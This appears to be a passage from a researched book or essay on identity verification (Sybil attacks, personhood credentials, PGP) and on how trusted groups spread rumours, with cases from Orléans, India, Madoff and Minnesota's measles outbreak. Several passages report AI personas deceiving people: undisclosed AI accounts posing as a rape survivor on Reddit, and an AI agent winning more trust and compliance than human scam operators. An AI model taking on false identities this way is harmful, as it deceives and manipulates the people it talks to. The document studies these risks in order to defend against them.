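Calling back a stranger only reaches whoever runs the account. The FBI warns that criminals use AI to generate large numbers of fake profiles, and make videos to "prove" an online contact is a real person. Ferrara describes the risk of manufactured "credible witnesses", whose accounts remain consistent over time and across platforms. For example, ten such witnesses in a Kingston neighbourhood group could all falsely report that the airport is in ruins.

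This is a Sybil attack, in which one actor controls many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts people. The name comes from a book about a woman with multiple personalities. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, asked in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) whether the members of a network could keep out false identities without a central authority to certify who is who.

If every account has to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute, an attacker with 100 times as much computing power can pass as 100 people. If accounts can take the test at different times, the attacker can keep reusing the same computers to create any number of identities. Members could instead vouch for newcomers, but once an attacker has enough false members, those members can vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, such attacks, called Sybil attacks, are always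 possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having similar resources and taking the test at the same time.

In *SybilGuard* (2006) and *SybilLimit* (2008), Haifeng Yu and colleagues tried to limit the damage from false accounts by using links that an attacker can't create alone. An attacker can make a million accounts and link them all to one another, but a link between a false account and an honest one, which the researchers called an attack edge, requires an honest person's agreement. If attack edges are scarce, the false accounts form a cluster with few links to everyone else.

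In SybilGuard, each account sends a "random route" from friend to friend through the network. For each friend a route might come from, an account chooses at random, in advance, which friend to pass it to. An honest person accepts a newcomer if their two routes cross. Routes from two honest accounts usually stay among honest accounts and are long enough that they will probably meet. To reach honest accounts, routes from false accounts have to cross an attack edge, which is a link between an honest account and a false one. Because the forwarding rules are fixed, all routes that cross the same edge in the same direction then follow the same path, so creating more accounts behind that edge doesn't create more paths.

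The length of the routes limits how many false accounts can get in. In a network of *n* honest accounts, SybilGuard needs routes of roughly √*n* log *n* steps and accepts up to about that many false accounts per attack edge. SybilLimit gives each account many short routes instead of a long one, which reduces the limit to roughly log *n*. In simulations with a million honest accounts, the limit was about 2,000 false accounts per attack edge for SybilGuard and about ten for SybilLimit.

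The method also assumes that honest people form one well-connected network. Bimal Viswanath and colleagues showed in 2010 that such defences mostly work by finding the community around the person doing the checking, so they can mistake a separate honest community for a group of fakes. A village whose residents have few links to outsiders could look much like a Sybil attack.

### AI personas that make friends

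False accounts were befriending real people long before language models. In *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. The accounts first sent friend requests to random users, and 19% accepted. They then sent requests to friends of those users, and 59% accepted, probably in part because they saw a mutual friend. The accounts made 3,055 friends in total. Each of these friendships is an attack edge, so at ten false accounts per edge, SybilLimit could admit about 30,000.

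SybilGuard was designed for stronger links, between people who trust each other offline. Winning that trust used to take a lot of human time. If befriending someone takes 200 messages at a minute each, one person needs more than 3,300 hours to make 1,000 friends, or nearly two years of full-time work, while an AI system can hold all 1,000 conversations at once.

AI may be better than people at gaining trust through messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, describes a week-long experiment in which people exchanged messages with human operators and an AI agent without knowing which was which. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The researchers also interviewed people who had worked in romance scams and found that the organisations running the scams already used language models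 widely.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some of the accounts took on false identities, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Members found out after the experiment, when the researchers told the moderators, and the resulting anger led the researchers not to publish.

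The Zurich accounts argued with strangers and didn't try to build friendships, while Gressel's agent worked one conversation at a time. Nobody has publicly documented a network of AI personas that spent months befriending the members of a community and then used their trust to spread a claim. But these studies undermine the assumption that links to honest people are scarce, at least for links people can form entirely through text. The remaining defences have to require something harder for an AI persona to provide than patient conversation.

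### What vouching proves

Users of PGP, an encryption program Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, faced an early version of this problem. PGP gives each user a public key, which others use to send them private messages and check their signatures. But anyone can create a key in someone else's name. Zimmermann's solution was a "web of trust", in which people check each other's identity, often in person, and then sign each other's keys. By default, the free version, GnuPG, accepts a key if one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people have signed it.

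In PGP, a signature on a key means only that the signer believed the key belonged to the person named. It isn't evidence that the person is honest, and users have to judge separately how carefully that person signs other keys. This is a narrower and more careful form of the chain of trust that Brodzinski proposed.

Few people ever used the web of trust, partly because PGP was hard to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email, and only a third succeeded. People also had to meet to compare keys, and gained little until their friends had done so too. Public signatures revealed who knew whom. In 2019, attackers added thousands of junk signatures to two well-known users' keys, so that importing the keys could break the software. GnuPG's developers responded by ignoring signatures from public key servers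 by default.

Vouching has lasted longer in open-source software, where volunteers who build programs together have a practical reason to check newcomers. Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, expects prospective developers to have existing developers sign their keys and support their applications. In early 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released a tool called Vouch, after AI had made it easy to flood projects with plausible but poor contributions. Projects that use it can require an existing participant to vouch for newcomers before accepting their work, and can share their vouch lists with other projects.

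A patient impostor can still earn this kind of trust. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Other accounts, which investigators suspect were part of the same operation, complained that the overworked maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 added hidden code for breaking into computers. A Microsoft engineer discovered it by chance while investigating a slow login. There is no sign that AI was involved, but the work consisted of text and code, which AI can now produce with little effort.

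### Meeting in person and personhood credentials

Meeting in person is much harder to automate. In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where everyone gathers at the same time and receives one token each without showing identification. This meets Douceur's requirement that everyone take the test at once, because a person can't be in two places at the same time. But it excludes people who can't travel or get time off, and organisers have to stop dishonest local hosts from inventing guests.

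Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a version that works online in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, would check that someone is a real person and give them one credential, which they could store on their phone. The person could prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. They would have a different pseudonym on each site, so a site could limit everyone to one account. Nobody could link a person's accounts on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer worked together.

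The credential limits the number of false accounts without limiting how many friends each account can have. An operator who wants 10,000 personas on one site would need 10,000 people's credentials. Some people would sell or rent theirs, or let an AI system use them. If renting each credential cost $20, the personas would cost $200,000, which would deter many scammers but not a government. Adler and colleagues recognise that people could transfer credentials, and suggest measures such as expiry dates and repeated checks.

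World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, is the largest attempt to issue proofs of personhood and the best-known example of the privacy objections. It has scanned the irises of more than ten million people, many of whom received cryptocurrency for taking part. World says its system lets users prove they are unique without revealing who they are. If iris data leaks, however, users can't change their irises as they would a password. In 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that the company had collected biometric data unlawfully and ordered it to delete the data.

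Governments could issue credentials using records they already hold. European Union law requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and a wallet could in principle prove that someone is a person without giving their name. But cryptographers warned in 2024 that the planned design could let services and issuers link a person's activities, which Adler's proposal rules out. Where a government punishes critics, such linking could make it unsafe for a witness to post.

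| Check | What passing it shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back to a known number | Whoever answers controls the relative's phone line | A hijacked number |
| Family word | The caller knows a shared secret | A leaked or forgotten word |
| PGP signature | The signer believed that a key belonged to a named person | A careless signer or a stolen key |
| Vouching in a software project | A participant was willing to accept the newcomer | Patient impostors |
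| Meeting in person | One body was present | Dishonest hosts; people who can't attend |
| Personhood credential | The account uses a credential issued to one person | Rented credentials; people who can't get one |

None of these checks shows that a person is honest or knows the facts. The student in Lucknow who added a leopard to his selfie would have qualified for a personhood credential, and so would the researchers who unknowingly worked for a Russian operation. The family would learn more about the airport from a photo of it beside a detail they request, such as today's newspaper, than from a credential, even if the account that posts the photo is unverified. AI can fake such a photo too, and the family would do better to find someone they know who can vouch for the account's owner and say where the owner lives.

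Verification can also shut out honest witnesses. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people who use government services, reports that visual identity checks can be inaccessible to them. One participant pointed out that this leaves them dependent on voice checks, which may be the easiest for AI to defeat. Another participant's family had agreed on code words after scammers made fake emergency calls to older people they knew.

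Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust and someone who can't use one method can try another. But if a site accepts five issuers that don't compare their records, one person could get five credentials and open five accounts. A neighbourhood group worried about an operator with ten thousand personas may reasonably accept a few duplicate accounts so that more of the real neighbours can join.

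## When do trusted networks spread falsehoods?

Even if every account in a neighbourhood group belongs to a real neighbour, the group can spread falsehoods. A network is useful for checking claims only while its members repeat true claims more readily than false ones. Fear, loyalty and outside persuasion can all stop them from doing so, even if most people who repeat a falsehood believe it.

### Fear in Orléans

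In May 1969, people in the French city of Orléans began to say that shopkeepers were drugging young women in fitting rooms and selling them into prostitution abroad. Nobody had gone missing. *Return to Orléans* (Asseraf, 2024) reconstructs the events from police archives. The rumour named six clothing shops, nearly all run by Jews. Henri Licht, who owned one of the shops, heard it on 24 May and dismissed it as schoolgirl gossip. Within about a week, people were harassing his staff in the street, customers were staying away, and a crowd was shouting threats outside his shop.

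Frightened people can act on a rumour without believing it, as some did after the 1934 earthquake in India. A mother in Orléans might tell her daughter to buy dresses elsewhere, just in case, and the daughter's friends might take this to mean that the mother believed the story. Shopping elsewhere was almost no trouble for them, but the shopkeepers lost their customers.

The rumour should have been easy to check. In one version, the police had found five women tied up in the back of Licht's shop. The police commissioner remarked that his own force would have known about it. But people shortened the chain of sources when they retold the story, so the imaginary policeman, usually a friend's father, seemed close enough to be credible. A week after Licht first heard the story, a parents' association asked the police to investigate.

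The Orléans rumour reused an existing plot. The police found that a magazine had published a nearly identical story, set in Grenoble, about a week before the rumour surfaced in local schools. The magazine didn't mention Jews, but antisemitic writers had accused Jews of trafficking women since the nineteenth century. People in the network attached the story to local shops and added apparent witnesses.

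The sociologist Edgar Morin, whose book made the Orléans rumour famous, spent three days in the city and treated the story as a spontaneous fantasy of adolescent girls. Chaumont's *Des paniques morales spontanées* (2012) challenges this account using sources that Morin neglected.

On 2 June both local newspapers, encouraged by the authorities, denounced the rumour as antisemitic. Political parties and anti-racist groups joined in, and by the second week of June people had stopped repeating it in public, though they may still have believed it. According to Tenoua's *There is always a Jew somewhere*, the crowd had responded to the denials by claiming that Jews had bought the press and the police. The campaign probably worked mainly by making the rumour shameful to repeat. A few months later, a very similar rumour spread in Amiens.

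### The killings in India

In June 2018 a video spread on WhatsApp in India that seemed to show a man on a motorbike snatching a child. Accompanying messages said this had happened in Bangalore and warned people to watch for kidnappers. The clip came from a safety film by a child welfare group in Pakistan, and somebody had cut the ending, in which the man returns the child. Mobs who believed such warnings killed an estimated ten people, according to the BBC's *Social media rumours in India*.

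The BBC counted at least 31 deaths in 23 attacks over two years, 20 of them between April and July 2018. It searched only English-language news and required several reports of each death, so it probably missed some. Two of the dead, Nilotpal Das and Abijeet Nath, had stopped at a village in Assam to ask for directions.

A doubtful warning can be a good reason to flee a possible dam failure, but not to attack a stranger. Suppose one in 100,000 strangers who pass through a village is a kidnapper, and a warning raises the chance to one in 1,000. A mob that attacked every stranger would still attack 999 innocent people for each kidnapper. Cautious parents could instead keep their children indoors and call the police.

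For *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, Banaji, Bhat and colleagues interviewed experts and held focus groups with WhatsApp users in four Indian states. Users repeatedly said that the sender was one of the most important factors in whether they passed a message on. They would accept even implausible messages from someone they trusted. Some who doubted a message kept quiet out of respect, much as young people in Delhi avoided correcting their elders.

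People who forwarded rumours about child kidnappers mostly distrusted strangers in general and greatly trusted their own group. Some thought passing on a warning was a civic duty, and others wanted to be the first to share local news. Banaji and colleagues distinguish these rumours from accusations of cow slaughter, which mobs have used to justify killing Muslims and members of other persecuted groups. In those cases, they blame prejudice more than misplaced trust, and they also blame politicians who accuse Muslims and reward their attackers.

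News media were also responsible. The researchers found that the stereotypes in WhatsApp messages often appeared on television and in newspapers at the same time, so people who looked for a second source could find false corroboration. WhatsApp made the rumours travel faster, but some mobs formed without it. One analysis cited by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributed 34 attacks on supposed kidnappers to social media, 24 to WhatsApp, 10 to suspicion and 6 to rumours that spread in other ways.

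Nobody used AI to make the Karachi clip, but people can now generate similar footage instead of having to find it. The Lucknow student's fake leopard, which also spread on WhatsApp, prompted forest teams to search for the animal. A synthetic clip of a kidnapping on a named local street could likewise lead people to search for a person.

### When a member's standing replaces checking

Affinity fraud exploits trust in insiders rather than the suspicion of outsiders that rumours about kidnappers exploit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, uses the term for investment scams that target an identifiable group, such as a church, an immigrant community or a profession. The SEC's *Affinity Fraud* explains that the fraudster often belongs to the group or pretends to, and persuades respected leaders to recommend the investment. Many of these leaders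 lose their own money too.

Many affinity frauds are Ponzi schemes, in which the organiser pays earlier investors with money from new ones. This makes honest recommendations very misleading. A woman who tells her friends at church that she has received every payment on time is truthfully reporting what she knows first-hand. But a Ponzi scheme also pays on time until it collapses, so her payments are almost no evidence that the investment is real, and payments to ten of her friends add little more.

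Bernard Madoff, who was arrested in December 2008, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. Investors lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of the money they had put in. Madoff was a prominent figure in Jewish philanthropy and sat on the board of Yeshiva University, and many of his clients came to him through charities, country clubs and friends. The foundation of the writer and Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel lost about $15 million, nearly everything it had.

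Those clients relied on Madoff's reputation when they could have asked an independent firm to confirm that his trades existed. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general reported that the agency had also never properly verified his trading, despite receiving six substantive complaints about him since 1992. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his firm. Banks and European funds without such ties also gave him billions, so loyalty explains only part of the fraud.

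Better evidence about loyalty would come from comparing how people choose investments inside and outside their own group. In a survey of 1,030 people, *Mechanisms of affinity fraud victimization* found that more religious people were more likely to choose an investor who shared their affinity. General trust was less strongly associated with that choice. The survey can't show that religion caused the choice, or that people would risk their real savings the same way.

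Members of a loyal group may also keep a fraud quiet after it fails. Another version of the *Affinity Fraud* guide warns that victims often try to settle matters within the group without telling the authorities, especially if respected leaders encouraged them to invest. Other congregations may then not hear about the fraud before the same fraudster approaches them.

### Measles among Somali Minnesotans

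In 2017 Minnesota had its largest measles outbreak in nearly three decades. Ehresmann (2019), an official who helped lead the state's response, reported 75 cases in the presentation *Measles in Minnesota*. Of these, 61 were in people of Somali descent and 68 were in unvaccinated people. Twenty-one patients needed hospital care.

Somali parents in Minnesota used to vaccinate their children at a higher rate than other parents in the state. Among children of Somali descent born there in 2004, 92% received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine by age two. Among those born in 2014, only 42% did. The rate for other children rose slightly, from 88% to 89%, so a statewide loss of confidence in vaccines can't explain the fall.

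The fear began with a real concern. In 2008 a local television report described parents worried about how many Somali children were in special education, and one parent blamed vaccines. Early studies disagreed about whether autism was unusually common among Somali children. A newer estimate, in The Pioneer's *Fear among Somali community compounds public health woe*, puts the rate among Somali four-year-olds at 3.5 times the rate for white children in the state, and researchers don't know why.

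Many parents trusted their own observations about vaccines and autism. *Why Parents Say No to Having Their Children Vaccinated against Measles*, a review, reports that one parent told researchers the evidence was the Somali children with autism they knew. But if 92% of all children have had a vaccine that has no effect on autism, about 92% of children with autism will have had it too. Knowing these children couldn't show parents whether autism was more common among vaccinated children than unvaccinated ones. Large studies have compared the two groups and found no link.

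Suaado Salah, a young mother, followed her friends' advice not to vaccinate her children, and both caught measles in 2017. She had survived measles as a child in Somalia, and it had killed her sister. Bangor Daily News' *Anti-vaccine activists spark a state's worst measles outbreak in decades* (2017), which tells her story, reports that activists spread the warning against vaccination too. They attended community health meetings, handed out pamphlets and invited Andrew Wakefield, whose fraudulent 1998 study had linked the MMR vaccine to autism. At one gathering in 2011, an armed guard kept out public health officials and reporters.

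Wakefield said he had only responded to Somali parents' existing concerns. He was partly right about the order of events, since doctors began to report refusals before his visits in 2010 and 2011. But vaccination kept falling for children born afterwards, and activists were still addressing parents during the outbreak. Nobody can say how much of the decline would have happened without them. Public institutions also left room for other explanations, because they could tell parents what didn't cause autism but not what did. MPR News' *Autism fears, measles spike among Minn. Somalis* (2011) quotes a call from within the community for officials to provide more research and services.

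### How trusted members helped

Health officials responded through people the community already trusted, including Somali medical staff, faith leaders and elected officials, as Hall, Banerjee and colleagues describe in *Measles Outbreak*. Because many Somalis prefer spoken information, health officials used radio, television and telephone lines on which about 500 people at a time could listen to a health professional. Imams and doctors also held joint sessions during Ramadan. Children's Minnesota's *Siman Nuurali on efforts to improve vaccination rates in Minnesota communities* describes how Nuurali and her colleagues at one hospital worked with imams, mosques and day cares. They talked about why vaccination mattered instead of concentrating on the lack of a link with autism.

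By the second week of May, Minnesotans were receiving 9,964 doses of MMR a week, up from 2,700 before the outbreak. These figures cover the whole state, and officials had also recommended giving many children their second dose early, so the increase doesn't measure how many Somali parents changed their minds.

A telephone survey offers better evidence about motives. Somali staff at the health department called 300 Somali families who had delayed the vaccine but had a total of 380 children vaccinated during the outbreak. Most said they did so because they feared measles. Imams and Somali nurses may have made the decision easier, but fear of the disease seems to have been the main reason. Even then, parents could disagree. One mother planned to vaccinate her two sick children as soon as they recovered, but their father still wanted to wait until their daughter spoke fluently.

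The improvement didn't last. The Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news site, reported that only 24% of Somali Minnesotan children born in 2021 had the vaccine by age two. It blamed disinformation and a drop in routine check-ups during the pandemic. Outreach had come in cycles, and the fear of autism remained after each outbreak ended.

### Cliques, bubbles and echo chambers

Close groups can settle on a belief simply because of who talks to whom. DiFonzo, Bourgeois and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Rumor clustering, consensus, and polarization* by connecting participants through computers in networks of 16 people, with 27 networks in the first experiment and 33 in the second. Participants discussed ambiguous situations, such as a professor being found dead, and then chose one of four rumours to explain each. One rumour was that an angry student had killed the professor.

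The researchers varied how people were connected. In "family" networks, people belonged to small, linked clusters, while in random networks, a person's contacts were less likely to know one another. Family networks produced pockets of people who all chose the same rumour. If four people each picked one of the four rumours at random, all four would agree about once in 64 times, so conversation accounted for most of the agreement. Beliefs also became more extreme, especially where neighbours agreed.

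Clusters make false corroboration more likely, but the experiment used situations with no known answer, so it measured agreement, not error. A clique could preserve a true belief just as well. People gained less confidence when their neighbours all disagreed with them, which suggests that links to people outside a cluster can help.

Whether such links help depends on how members regard outsiders. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear relevant voices, perhaps by accident, from echo chambers, where members have learned to distrust those voices. Hearing the missing evidence can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber.

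Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a mother thinks there is a 30% chance that a vaccine is dangerous, and then hears health officials say it is safe. If she believes they would call a safe vaccine safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 10% of the time, her estimate should fall to about 4%. If she believes they would call the vaccine safe whether or not it was, her estimate should stay at 30%, however often they repeat the claim. If a friend predicted that officials would deny the danger, each denial also makes the friend seem better informed.

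At a meeting in Minneapolis during the outbreak, the activist Mark Blaxill told about 90 people that official assurances about vaccines should make them sceptical. When two paediatricians then disputed the activists' claims, people booed. The people of Orléans who thought Jews had bought the police had also protected their belief by distrusting officials.

People in a bubble need information, but those in an echo chamber first need a reason to trust whoever provides it. A joint session with an imam and a doctor can supply both. Nguyen thinks people may have to rebuild their beliefs almost from scratch to leave an echo chamber, because each belief affects whom they trust about the others.

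### When distrust is reasonable

People sometimes have good reason to trust their own group over official sources. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service told Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, that it was treating their "bad blood", while it withheld treatment for syphilis to study the disease. A neighbour who advised these men to doubt the doctors would have been right.

The shopkeepers in Orléans also had reason to rely on one another. Licht realised that the rumour was aimed at Jews after he compared notes with other owners. The government's representative in the region publicly doubted this and suggested that Jews had talked themselves into feeling persecuted. The shopkeepers judged the rumour better than he did, but they also suspected an organised plot, and the police found no evidence of one.

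Nguyen argues that people must depend on others for most of what they know, so members of an echo chamber are sometimes not fully responsible for their false beliefs. Someone raised among honest but mistaken people may reason quite well from what they tell her.

This justifies the distrust more than the beliefs that replace it. If officials have lied before, a parent may reasonably ignore their assurances, but that doesn't make Wakefield's claims any more likely to be true. She would still need to ask how her friends know, and whether anyone outside the group who has no stake in the answer agrees with them.

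### People with nobody to ask

Some people have no trusted network that can help them. A new immigrant may trust relatives abroad who know nothing about local hospitals. A widower may have outlived his friends, and someone who has left a strict religious community may have relatives who no longer answer. People who fear being cut off like this may also avoid questioning their group's beliefs. Being alone also makes people easier to deceive under pressure, as in the fake kidnapping call to a mother in California.

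People outside a network also have nobody to vouch for them. New Internationalist reported that the victims of India's mobs included beggars, transgender people, people with mental illness and strangers to the area. Unlike a villager, a man asking for directions could not call on neighbours who had known him for years.

People can lose contact with even a close community. During a federal immigration crackdown in Minneapolis that began in late 2025, many Somali families were afraid to leave home. One clinic's discussion group for mothers moved online, and an imam said enforcement had put talk about vaccines on hold. The clinic set up a hotline and arranged home visits. MPR News' *One year in, Minneapolis clinic puts community at the center of healthcare* (2026) reports that the clinic handled 826 urgent calls over about four months, with more than 150 volunteer doctors.

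The volunteers brought medicine and food, and nobody measured whether they also corrected false beliefs. But they reached people an online correction might have missed. The clinic's founder, Munira Maalimisaq, found that some patients didn't know how to set up MyChart, the online service they needed to contact their doctors.
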